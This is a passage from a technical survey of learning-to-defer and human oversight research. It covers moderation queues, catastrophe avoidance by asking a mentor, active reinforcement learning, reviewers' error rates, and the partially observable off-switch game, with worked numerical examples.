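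BACID's average regret per period is at most of order w√(KL) + K, even if arrivals and staffing change over time. Using only the classifier, or sending everything for review, can lead to regret of order L. For a single type and a lifetime of 10,000, regret per period would be about 100 under BACID's bound but could reach several thousand under either alternative. In simulations, BACID did substantially better than rules that ignore congestion.

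Unlike KL-PBD's regret per case, this regret doesn't shrink to zero as the number of cases grows. This is mostly because the benchmarks differ. Saketos and colleagues compare their learner with a rule whose cases wait in the same queue, while Lykouris and Weng use a benchmark with no waiting. Lykouris and Weng prove that any fixed deterministic rule has a regret of at least √L/6 per period in some settings, even if the platform knows the average costs.

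### Why sending a post for review may not produce a label

A platform that has to learn the averages could replace r with an optimistic estimate, one near the top of the range that fits the data. It would then send posts of poorly known types for review more often. Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail completely, because the reviewers may never reach those posts.

Their example has two types of post, text and video. The platform already knows that half of the text posts are harmful, but it has no data on videos, of which 95% are harmful. Text posts stay relevant 96 times as long as videos, so the platform sends far more of them for review. The reviewers always take a post from the longer queue. As a result, with probability at least 1 − 2/T, they don't label a single video in all T periods. Without labels, the platform uses its default and keeps every video.

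The optimistic estimate measures only how much a review might improve the decision on that one post. For a video, even the most optimistic estimate of this benefit is small, because the video is relevant for such a short time. The estimate leaves out how the label would help with all later videos, which the platform could remove once it knew that most are harmful.

This problem doesn't arise in the same way for KL-PBD, because it has only one answer it can give without a review. Once its labels show that deferring isn't worthwhile, that answer is the only option left. A moderation system still has to choose between keeping and removing a post. It may need labels to make that choice even when a review isn't worthwhile for the post itself, as in the base game when the loss from a consultation is more than half the loss from an error.

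The learning version of their algorithm, OLBACID, therefore reserves some reviews for collecting labels.

1. It keeps or removes a new post according to the average cost observed so far for its type.
2. It calculates a range of plausible values for the true average. If the range extends beyond a small margin on both sides of zero, the platform can't yet tell whether to keep or remove such posts. It then puts the post in a separate label queue, unless that queue already holds a post.
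3. Otherwise, it applies the admission rule of BACID with the optimistic estimate of r.
4. The reviewers take the post in the label queue first. If there is none, they follow the order of BACID.

In the example, the first video goes into the label queue as soon as there is room, and the reviewers see it next. Since the label queue holds only one post at a time, a new type can't flood the reviewers with requests. The proof also limits the number of these reviews, to at most about 650 per type in a million periods if the average cost of every type is at least 0.9 away from zero and individual costs are +1 or −1.

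For a few types and a fixed window length, the average regret of OLBACID is at most of order √L, where L is the lifetime, plus learning terms that shrink as T grows. If the averages are all well away from zero, the learning terms become no larger than √L once T reaches about L. If the averages can be arbitrarily close to zero, T must reach about L^1.5. With a lifetime of 10,000 periods, this takes 10,000 periods in the first case and a million in the second, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. After that, the bound comes mainly from delays and unused capacity.

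Separate queues and estimates work poorly when there are many types, because most types will have few posts and few labels. Lykouris and Weng extend the algorithm to posts described by d numerical features, and assume that the average loss from keeping or removing a post is a weighted sum of those features. A label for one type then improves the estimates for others, much as labels for nearby questions help the classifiers that use embeddings. The algorithm also groups types with similar review times into the same queue. Its guarantee depends on d and the number of groups instead of the number of types. The guarantee also includes an extra term proportional to the differences in review speed within a group, so it would be weaker if quick text reviews and slow video reviews shared a queue.

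## Mistakes that cannot be averaged out

In most of the models so far, a system can make up for early errors by doing well later, because regret adds up losses over the whole stream. But a hospital can't undo the harm to patients it misdiagnosed in its first month by diagnosing later ones correctly. Some researchers therefore require the error rate to stay below a limit at all times, or treat every decision as having some chance of ending the whole run. Related work on active reinforcement learning studies systems that give up some reward to see how well they did, and in which a single observation can affect many later decisions.

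### An error limit that applies at every moment

*The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* models a hospital that sees patients one at a time during a pandemic. The hospital knows each patient's measurements, such as temperature and blood oxygen. It either tests the patient, which reveals whether they are infected, or predicts the result and gets no feedback. A test therefore works like a deferral. The hospital has to use as few tests as possible while ensuring that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors among all patients so far never exceeds a limit α.

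The hospital can't offset early errors with later successes under this rule. If α is 5%, it can make no errors among its first 19 patients and at most one among its first 39.

The paper assumes that patients come independently from one distribution. Each has a score z, a weighted sum of the d measurements, and the probability of infection is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score of zero means a 50% chance of infection, and a prediction is less likely to be wrong as the score moves away from zero. The hospital does not know the weights or the distribution of measurements at the start.

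The benchmark is an oracle that knows both. It tests every patient whose score is within some threshold of zero and predicts for the rest. Each prediction uses up part of the error allowance, and this rule reserves the allowance for the patients whose predictions are most certain. The oracle's task is easier than the learner's because it only has to meet the limit on average at the end of the stream.

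The learner's algorithm, SCOUT, works as follows.

1. It estimates the weights from patients it has tested, and the distribution of measurements from a separate set of patients, tested or not.
2. It calculates the threshold that would meet a limit somewhat stricter than α if these estimates were exact.
3. It widens that threshold to allow for errors in the estimated weights.
4. It tests the patient if the score is within the widened threshold, and otherwise predicts.

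The safety margins in steps 2 and 3 shrink as data accumulate. With high probability, SCOUT tests everyone the oracle would test, and after a start-up period its number of extra tests is at most of order

√(dT log(T/δ)/(p\*λ)).

Here p\* is the share of patients that the oracle tests, and λ measures how much the tested patients vary in the direction where they vary least. The rate is √T for much the same reason as in the base game with c below one half. The oracle tests a fixed share of patients, so SCOUT gets labels steadily without any extra tests. After t patients, its estimates are off by about 1/√t, and the share of patients it tests unnecessarily is also about 1/√t. Adding up 1/√t over T patients gives about 2√T. If the oracle never needs to test, SCOUT no longer gets these labels, and the paper leaves that case open.

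Under a 5% limit, the error rate among untested patients can be much higher than 5%, because the correct results of tests count towards the average. In the paper's model, scores lie between −1 and 1, so the probability of infection is always between 27% and 73%, and every prediction has at least a 27% chance of being wrong. To meet a 5% limit, the oracle has to test at least 81% of patients, and SCOUT's few extra tests are on top of that. The paper suggests extending the method to a wider range of scores and setting separate limits for missed infections and false alarms.

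The guarantee also needs very long streams of patients. By the paper's formulas, with two measurements and a 5% limit, the margin for errors in the weights would make SCOUT test every patient until tens of millions had been tested. The simulations used a simplified version of SCOUT on synthetic patients, with two or eight measurements and limits of 5% or 10%. SCOUT's error rate started far below the limit and rose towards it without exceeding it, while the oracle's often exceeded it. These results support the idea of a cautious threshold that relaxes over time, but the simulations didn't test it on real patients, whose risk may not follow a logistic model.

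### When survival probabilities multiply

An error limit still permits a steady stream of errors. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies errors that can't be repaired. In its model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run.

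Small risks matter much more when the chances of surviving each round are multiplied than when losses are averaged. An extra risk of one in a thousand per round adds only 0.001 to the average loss, but a system that takes it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 10,000. The total extra risk over all rounds therefore has to shrink towards zero as the horizon T grows, whereas with ordinary regret only the average has to.

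In each round, the system sees an input described by n numbers and either acts or queries a mentor, who is the overseer. A query is a deferral because the mentor acts in the system's place, and the system sees that action. The system never observes the payoffs, just as a driver who gets home safely doesn't find out how likely a crash was. Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the system's, so low regret guarantees little safety if the mentor is unsafe. The share of rounds with a query also has to shrink towards zero.

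### Why similarity alone is not enough

Plaut and colleagues assume that a system can safely reuse advice from a similar case, which they call local generalization. If the system at input x takes the action the mentor chose at input x′, instead of the mentor's action at x, its probability of survival changes by at most L times the distance between x and x′. Even so, they prove that any algorithm whose share of queries shrinks to zero has worst-case regret approaching 1, which means that the system is almost certain not to survive in a situation where the mentor certainly would.

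The proof divides the inputs, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1, into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 queries, and L is 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a query, so the system has to guess in them. It takes the risky action about 450,000 times. Each time, the chance of causing a catastrophe is at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. Together, these risks reduce the chance of avoiding a catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000.

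The number of sections has to be much larger than the number of queries but much smaller than the number of rounds. With a million sections, most would still have no query, but each mistake would do so little harm that the system would have at least a 61% chance of surviving even if it were wrong every time.

### What makes safe learning possible

The mentor in this construction can follow any pattern of safe actions across the sections. Learning becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough. It is sufficient for the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, the measure used for apple tasting. It is also sufficient for the class to have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way, if the inputs are not too concentrated. Cut-off rules on a line have an infinite Littlestone dimension but a VC dimension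 of 1, so they meet the second condition when the inputs are spread out enough. This limit on concentration excludes the boundary-searching adversary from the section on embeddings.

Local generalization is still necessary because, without it, a single departure from the mentor's policy could make catastrophe certain. The system would then have to avoid all mistakes. Plaut and colleagues show that avoiding all mistakes is impossible with few queries, even when the policy class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are spread out.

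Their algorithm combines random queries with a check for unfamiliar cases.

1. It queries the mentor at random with a small probability and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor's answer.
2. In each round, it picks a policy according to these weights, which proposes an action.
3. It looks for the most similar earlier case in which it queried the mentor and the mentor took that action.
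4. If that case is too far away, it queries the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The random queries limit the number of mistakes, and the familiarity check in steps 3 and 4 limits the harm from each one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version. With k random queries, the system makes about T/k mistakes, ignoring a factor that depends on the class and on log k. If it acts only within a distance ε of earlier advice, each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk, so the total extra risk is about LεT/k. The familiarity check needs about 1/εⁿ further queries to cover the space of inputs, so a smaller ε lowers the risk but requires more queries.

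For a million cases, each described by a single number, they set k to about 31,600 and ε to 0.001. The system then makes about 32 mistakes, which add about 0.032L of risk in total, and the check adds about 1,000 queries. The system makes so few mistakes because some policy in the class always matches the mentor, like the flawless benchmark of Gangrade and colleagues. If even the best policy in the class sometimes disagreed with the mentor, the usual bound of T/√k would allow about 5,600 mistakes, and the total risk would no longer be small.

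The next table shows how the two papers' bounds depend on n for a million cases. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a case (n) | Queries, 2024 version | Regret, 2024 version | Queries, 2025 version | Regret, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 31,600 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.06 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 534,000 | 0.28 | 316,000 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

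In general, the 2024 version has regret of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T and makes about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) queries. The 2025 version has regret of about T^(−1/(2n+2)) and makes about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) queries. At a million cases, the omitted logarithm alone multiplies the regret by about 14, which leaves little or no guarantee when n is 2 or more. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't ready for practical use. The method also needs exact distances between cases, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

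The result still shows that deferral can provide information that a system could not safely get by itself. The 2025 paper gives the example of two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. If the system tries the wrong one, it cannot recover, whatever it learns later. A mentor can point out the good action before the system tries either. The paper extends the guarantee to settings where actions determine which situations come next and some can never be undone. One wrong step can then lose the reward of all remaining rounds, so the regret can be as large as T + 1 times the total extra risk. The regret still grows more slowly than T, because the total extra risk shrinks as T grows.

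### Caution without a mentor

A system can be cautious without a mentor if it has a safe way to do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), the system either abstains, for a reward of zero, or follows an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It learns only when it acts, as in the setting of Cortes and colleagues. The policy is known to work on one familiar type of input, and its reward changes gradually as inputs get further from that type.

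If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance from the familiar input is infinite, an algorithm that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every input is far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. Suppose a stream has 1,000 inputs, all at a distance of 1,000, and acting gives a reward of either 1 every time or −999 every time. A system that never acts misses out on a total reward of 1,000 in the first case, and one that acts even once loses at least 999 in the second. If a reliable mentor revealed whether acting was safe, the system could find out without taking that risk.

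When inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm keeps regret below order T. It experiments only where inputs are familiar enough to limit the possible harm, and stops where the evidence shows that acting is harmful. As with the mentor algorithms, the regret bound gets much worse as the number of dimensions grows.

### Paying to see a reward

A reinforcement learning system chooses a series of actions to collect as much reward as possible, and it usually observes every reward. In active reinforcement learning, the system sees a reward only if it pays a query cost c. Krueger, Evans and colleagues first presented this setting at a workshop in 2016 (*Active Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but each evaluation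 by a doctor costs £5,000. If two treatments look almost equally good after 200 patients, the researchers have to decide whether another evaluation is worth the money.

In this model, a query shows the system the result of its action, whereas a deferral replaces the action. A query can't save a patient from a bad treatment, so it always leaves the system worse off by c in that round, however small c is, and only the information can justify it. This model has no counterpart to the base game's threshold at one half. Krueger and colleagues place the simplest version, with K treatments and no other structure, in the hard class, with worst-case regret of order T^(2/3).

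### Why the value of a query is hard to compute

A single observation often has no value by itself. Suppose treatment A is known to work 60% of the time, and treatment B has worked for five of ten patients. If all success rates for B seemed equally likely at the start, its estimated rate is now 50%. One more success would raise it to only 54%, so the next observation can't change which treatment looks better. A system that values one query at a time would stop here, even though B still has about a 25% chance of being the better treatment. B would need at least four more successes for its estimated rate to pass A's, so the system has to consider a series of queries and what it would do after each possible result.

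Finding the best strategy exactly takes too much computation. For K treatments that either work or fail, tested on T patients, Krueger and colleagues count on the order of T^(2K) possible states of knowledge, which is about a trillion for two treatments and 1,000 patients. Scoring each treatment separately and picking the highest score doesn't work either, because the value of learning about one treatment can depend on all the others.

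Several standard methods fail in a more basic way, because they never query. Optimistic methods assume the rewards are as high as the evidence allows, and Thompson sampling picks one plausible set of rewards at random. Both then plan as if those rewards were known, which leaves no reason to query. Methods that learn the value of each action from experience learn to avoid querying, because its value is always c lower than that of taking the same action without a query.

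When actions come in sequences, the value of a query also depends on where in the sequence the reward comes. Suppose a delivery robot always goes through the same three corridors before choosing between two doors. It shouldn't ask for feedback on the corridors, since it has to go through them anyway. If the choice comes first and each door leads to its own corridors, every reward along both routes helps the robot choose. One query can then improve every later trip. The robot can also learn where the corridors lead without using queries, and use this to decide which rewards to ask about.

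In the simplest version, with independent outcomes and a known number of rounds, the best plan is to query for some time and then stop for good. If a query isn't worth making now, it won't be worth making later, because the system learns nothing by waiting and has fewer rounds left in which to use the answer. When the environment may change, there is no point after which the system should stop querying for good.

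### Early heuristics and later methods

Krueger and colleagues proposed a rule called the mind-changing cost heuristic. It estimates how many queries in a row would bring the second-best option level with the best, and multiplies that number by the cost per query, c. The system keeps querying while this total is below a tuning factor times the expected loss from committing to the current best option. For example, with a factor of 1, if changing its mind would take about 50 queries at a cost of 2 each, the system queries as long as the expected loss from committing now is more than about 100. In simulations with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50, the rule never quite beat the best alternative but was more reliable across the two costs.

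For sequences of actions, they tested rules that estimate the value of each reward separately and rules that simulate the future to choose a number of queries. The first kind did better in a maze where most steps were unavoidable, because it skipped the useless queries. The second kind did better in a simple chain of states, where never querying also did remarkably well at the higher query cost. They warned against treating these small experiments as a rigorous evaluation.

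Schulze and Evans instead used tree search, which simulates many possible futures before each decision. The existing algorithm, BAMCP, queried far too little. In its simulations, the learner didn't use what it had just seen, so simulated queries looked worthless. The system then didn't query in reality either, so the learner never improved. Their version, BAMCP++, lets the simulated learner learn from simulated queries and averages several simulations before judging an option. In a test with more than 15 rounds and two options that succeeded 20% and 80% of the time, it did nearly as well as a system that made three queries and otherwise always chose the better option.

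They also compared it with the mind-changing rule and with First-N, which queries each action in each state the first N times. The query cost was 0.5, and the table shows average total returns.

| Task | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems with five states | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
| Early choice, ten states, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 | 22.8 |
| Early choice, ten states, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

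BAMCP++ lost its lead on the longest task because it had the same number of simulations to search a much larger tree. First-N wasted some queries but had more time to benefit from the rest. First-N also had an advantage in these tests because all the rewards were about equally noisy, so the same N suited every action.

Later work allows for rewards that the system can't always see, even if it accepts a penalty to do so. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) treats active reinforcement learning as a special case of a model in which a separate process, the monitor, determines which rewards are visible. In one example, pressing a button turns monitoring on but incurs a penalty. The system has to press the button to learn the best policy, even though that policy never presses it.

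*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) also covers rewards that are never visible, for instance because no supervisor works in the evening. Its algorithm systematically tries to observe every reward it can, then assumes the worst about those it has never seen. It learned faster than an earlier method on about four dozen benchmarks, and the paper proves the first bound on how much experience such a system needs. The bound is relative to the best policy under that worst-case assumption. The system may forever avoid an action whose result can never be seen, even if that action is the best one available.

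## Overseers who err or hold different information

The results so far mostly assume that a deferral reveals the truth. If the overseer sometimes errs at random, the filter in the base game needs more consultations but can still learn which answer is better. If the overseer consistently makes the same kind of mistake, the filter learns the mistake, and further consultations increase its confidence in it.

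### Random errors

Suppose the overseer gives the wrong label with probability η, independently for each message. If a share p of the messages is harmful, the expected share of "harmful" labels is

η + (1 − 2η)p.

At η = 0.2, the overseer labels 50.6% of messages harmful in a stream that is 51% harmful, and 49.4% in one that is 49% harmful. The gap between the two streams shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2, which is a factor of 1 − 2η. The number of labels needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the same precision takes 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many consultations. For the stream that is 40% harmful, the number of consultations over a million messages rises from about 690 to 1,920.

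In the worst case, the filter does better to accept some loss of precision than to request 2.8 times as many labels. Its regret after n consultations is now about

kn + T/((1 − 2η)√n),

where k is again the extra loss per label. The best n and the resulting regret both grow by the factor (1 − 2η)^(−2/3), which is about 1.4 at η = 0.2. For a million messages at c = 1, consultations rise from 10,000 to about 14,100 and the total loss from 15,000 to about 21,100.

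| Overseer's error rate η | Consultations for the same precision | Consultations and regret after rebalancing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times | 1.2 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 40% | 25 times | 2.9 times |

The last column assumes that c already includes the harm from the overseer's mistakes on deferred cases. If it doesn't, a deferral has an expected loss of c + η, and a coin toss has a lower expected loss when c + η exceeds one half. A review with c = 0.35 is then worthwhile for its own sake if the overseer is perfect, but not if the overseer errs 20% of the time. That error rate moves the filter from the easy class to the hard one.

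Random errors don't change which label is in the majority, so the filter doesn't need to correct for them when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With unequal losses, it needs the error rate η. If wrongly allowing a message loses 10 and wrongly blocking one loses 1, the filter should block when more than one message in eleven is harmful. An overseer with η = 0.2 marks 20% of a harmless stream as harmful, so a filter that uses the uncorrected labels would block everything. If η is known, the filter can estimate the true share of harmful messages by subtracting η from the observed share and dividing the result by 1 − 2η.

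An operator might send each message to three reviewers and take the majority verdict, which lowers a 20% error rate to about 10% if their errors are independent. But for estimating a proportion near one half, three reviews of one message provide less information than single reviews of three different messages.

Repeated review is more useful for methods that rule something out after one label. The explorer of Gangrade and colleagues permanently removes a rule after one observed mistake. If the overseer is wrong 1% of the time, a perfect rule has about a 63% chance of being removed within 100 reviews of cases it answers. A few wrong labels can lead the filter to defer everything. The hull-based classifiers have a similar weakness, because one wrongly labelled point can stretch a hull far into another label's region.

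### Consistent errors

Suppose 40% of the messages in one stream are harmful and the overseer is always right. In a second stream, 60% are harmful, but the overseer mistakes a third of the harmful messages for harmless ones. In both streams, 40% of the overseer's labels are "harmful". If the messages have no visible features, the filter can't distinguish the streams, however many labels it requests.

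Allowing is better in the first stream and blocking is better in the second, each by 0.2 per message. At c = 1, the lower bound for these two proportions is therefore an average extra loss of 0.1 per message, the same as without an overseer. The filter's records would look much better, because its estimate would converge on 40%.

Such a filter has low regret when measured against the overseer's labels. Some of the earlier results explicitly use this standard, including those of Plaut and colleagues and the gas experiment of Gangrade and colleagues. The standard is reasonable when the aim is to reproduce the overseer's decisions, but it doesn't measure accuracy.

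Finding a consistent error requires information from outside the game, such as later outcomes or a more reliable reviewer. In the second stream, a third of the messages that the overseer marks as harmless are harmful. A reliable reviewer who rechecked ten of the messages marked harmless would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one error. A second reviewer with the same training and guidelines might repeat the mistake, so agreement between the two would not be good evidence that they are right.

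### Experts whose skill and availability change

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* allows the available experts, their accuracy and the loss from consulting them to change from case to case. Its learner gets feedback even when it answers by itself, which requires a source of truth other than the experts. In the base game, which has no such source, a learner couldn't tell whether an expert was tired or the stream had changed.

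The algorithm keeps a linear score for each label and each expert, and normally picks the available action with the highest score. With a probability of about t^(−1/3) after t cases, it instead picks an available action at random. Over T cases, its regret is at most of order N^(3/2)T^(2/3), ignoring factors for the size of the inputs and rules, where N is the number of labels plus the number of experts. Doubling N raises this bound by a factor of about 2.8.

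An opponent may choose the inputs and the available experts in advance, but each label comes from a fixed distribution that depends on the input. The theorem also assumes that one linear rule is the best in its class on every case, under the smoother loss that the algorithm uses for training. If two experts swap specialities halfway through, the inputs must contain enough information for a single rule to follow the change.

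The paper proves a faster rate, of order √T, under a further condition that leaves little reason to defer. Each label's score is its probability of being right, and each available expert's score is 1 minus the expected loss from consulting them. One label or expert must always have at least 1 − 1/√T of the total score, which is 99.9% for a million cases. Because the labels' scores add up to 1, one label has to be almost certainly right and every available expert has to be nearly as bad as a wrong answer. A single expert with an expected loss of 0.5 would reduce the top label's share to at most two thirds. The paper doesn't claim that its experimental data meet this condition.

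In the main experiment, the learner sorted 100,000 news articles into four categories with the help of three simulated experts. At first, each expert was always right in two categories and guessed in the others, but these specialities changed during the run. The learner mostly chose experts who were accurate on the given article, and its overall accuracy rose. The experiment used a different update rule and exploration rate from the theorem, so it supports the general approach more than the bound.

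### A fallible human beside a costly expert

*Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) keeps selective feedback but adds a second human. Its main example is early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. An apprentice clinician diagnoses each patient as normal, mildly impaired or at risk of dementia. The system, called a mediator, can accept that diagnosis, replace it with its own or ask a senior doctor to decide.

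Suppose an error has a loss of 1, overruling the apprentice adds 0.1, and a request has a loss of 0.6. The mediator's model gives a patient a 70% chance of being normal and a 25% chance of being mildly impaired. If the apprentice says "mildly impaired", the expected loss is 0.75 for accepting and 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 for overruling, so the mediator should overrule. If the model instead gives the three diagnoses chances of 38%, 35% and 27%, and the apprentice picks the least likely, the expected loss is 0.73 for accepting, 0.62 + 0.1 = 0.72 for overruling and 0.6 for a request, so the mediator should ask.

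This rule is best if the model's probabilities are correct. While the model is still learning, a system that follows the rule can stop asking too early, like the greedy systems described earlier. Standard bandit methods don't help, because most of the actions they would try give no feedback.

UMPIRE, the method of Jarrett and colleagues, lowers the assumed loss from a request when the label would probably improve the model a lot. The assumed loss is almost zero at the start and rises to its full value as the model improves. The rule is meant to separate cases that the model hasn't learned yet from cases that are unpredictable even with more data, since a label helps future decisions mainly in the first kind.

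UMPIRE had the lowest regret in experiments on six datasets with an apprentice who was wrong about half the time. Over 2,000 Alzheimer's cases, it wrongly accepted the apprentice's answer about 90 times, compared with about 305 for the rule without a discount and about 128 for a method that made about as many requests but at random times. Jarrett and colleagues also added noise to the expert's answers on synthetic data, and UMPIRE's advantage shrank as the noise increased. Noisy labels make it harder to tell which cases the model could still learn.

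The mediator doesn't learn how reliable the apprentice is. It judges the apprentice's answer only by the model's probabilities, so a skilled apprentice's answer counts no more than a careless one's. The expert's decision also serves as the truth, so consistent errors by the expert go undetected.

### How accurately people review

To use these formulas, an operator needs an error rate for the reviewers. Recent studies give some idea of it, but none measures quite what the deferral game requires.

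In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants used a coding agent to write six short Python functions, in an order that varied between participants. Some tasks had no defect, some had an obvious one and some had a silent one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, participants were confident while missing silent defects. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose a particular fault. Another reviewer running the same checks would probably miss the same defects, so these would be consistent errors in the deferral game.

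In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed court cases rather than an AI system's answers. They checked whether each case met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against a party who has not responded. In 204 paired comparisons, an AI assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and reduced their time per requirement by 25.9%. The reported gains imply an error rate of about 12% without the assistant and 6% with it. If those errors were random, matching the precision of a perfect overseer's labels would take about 1.7 times as many labels without the assistant and about 1.3 times as many with it.

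Showing reviewers the system's answer can greatly reduce the value of their labels. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
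|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Suppose that every time readers misrated a mammogram shown with a wrong suggestion, they did so by adopting the suggestion. Inexperienced readers would then have agreed with about 80% of the suggestions, whether right or wrong, so their labels would contain no information about the system's accuracy. If a system learned from these labels and stopped deferring once its measured accuracy was reliably above 75%, it would eventually stop even if all its answers were wrong. Labels from very experienced readers would still contain some information, but measuring accuracy with the same precision would take about a dozen times as many labels as with a perfect overseer. The experimenters simulated the AI and chose its error rate, so these figures don't transfer directly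 to clinics. They are still a good reason to have overseers decide before they see the system's answer, at least on a random sample of cases.

Workload might also affect accuracy, but the evidence is an argument about capacity rather than a measurement. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that when thorough review takes more time than is available, some outputs go unreviewed or each gets less attention. Suppose a team checks 1,000 outputs, of which 5% are wrong, and catches 90% of the errors. It finds 45 and misses 5. If the volume doubles and the detection rate falls to 45%, the team still finds 45 but misses 55, so an operator who tracks only the errors found would see no change.

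In the queue models, overloaded experts take longer but remain accurate. If they hurry, η rises with the number of deferrals, and a system that defers more to improve its estimates may get worse labels. None of these studies varies the number of deferrals and measures reviewers' errors against known answers. An operator could measure these errors by occasionally adding cases with known answers to the reviewers' workload.

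### When each side knows something different

An overseer can be perfectly rational and still lack information that the system has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study this with a game in which a human and an AI assistant have the same goal but each see only part of the situation. The assistant can act, switch itself off or wait. Waiting carries no penalty and defers to the human, who decides whether the action goes ahead.

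In the original off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the human knows everything that the assistant knows, so the assistant can always defer without loss. Garber and colleagues show that this remains true even if neither knows the full situation, as long as the assistant has no relevant information that the human lacks. If the human has no relevant information that the assistant lacks, the assistant never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human better information can make the assistant defer less.

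In their example, the assistant has code that would delete some files. It knows whether the code is of type A or type B, but only the human can know which version of the operating system is running. All six combinations are equally likely. Not running the code has a payoff of 0, and running it has the following payoffs.

| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
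| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the assistant's best plan is always to wait. The human then allows the code on version 2.0 and stops it otherwise, which gives an average payoff of 1.

Now suppose the human sees the full version number. If the assistant always waits, the human allows the code on versions 1.1 and 2.0, for an average payoff of 7/6. The human and the assistant can do better if the assistant runs code A immediately and waits only with code B. The human then infers that any deferred code is code B, and stops it only on version 1.0. The average payoff rises to 4/3, and the assistant defers half as often.

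The human can make better use of their extra knowledge if they also know the type of code, and the assistant can reveal the type by deferring only in some cases. If the assistant could tell the human the type, always deferring would again be among the best plans. But Garber and colleagues show that allowing more messages can also reduce deferral when the messages can't convey everything the assistant knows.

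This effect has no counterpart in partial monitoring, which treats the overseer as a fixed source of labels. The feedback matrix stays the same whatever rule the system follows, and the overseer draws no conclusions from being asked. In the off-switch game, the human's best response depends on when the assistant defers. But the game lasts only one round, so neither side learns from experience. Consulting the human also never adds to the loss. The examples prove that giving the human better information can reduce deferral, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often this happens in practice.

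Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, study repeated decisions in which a machine gives a recommendation and a human with other information chooses the action. Both then see the action and its reward. If the machine has N₁ possible rules for giving advice, its worst-case regret over T rounds is at least of order √(TN₁), even if the human follows a fixed rule and has only two actions. If the two shared their information and fully knew each other's rules, the regret would be at most √(2TK ln(N₁N₂)), where K is the number of actions and N₂ is the number of rules the human might follow.

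For a million rounds, 1,000 advice rules, two actions and one human rule, the first expression is about 31,600, ignoring its constant, and the second is about 5,300. The machine observes what the human did after its advice but not what the human would have done after different advice, so in the worst case it has to try its rules almost one by one. Bordt and von Luxburg identify a condition under which each side can learn to act well independently of the other. Under that condition, the bound for the same example with two possible recommendations is about 10,500.
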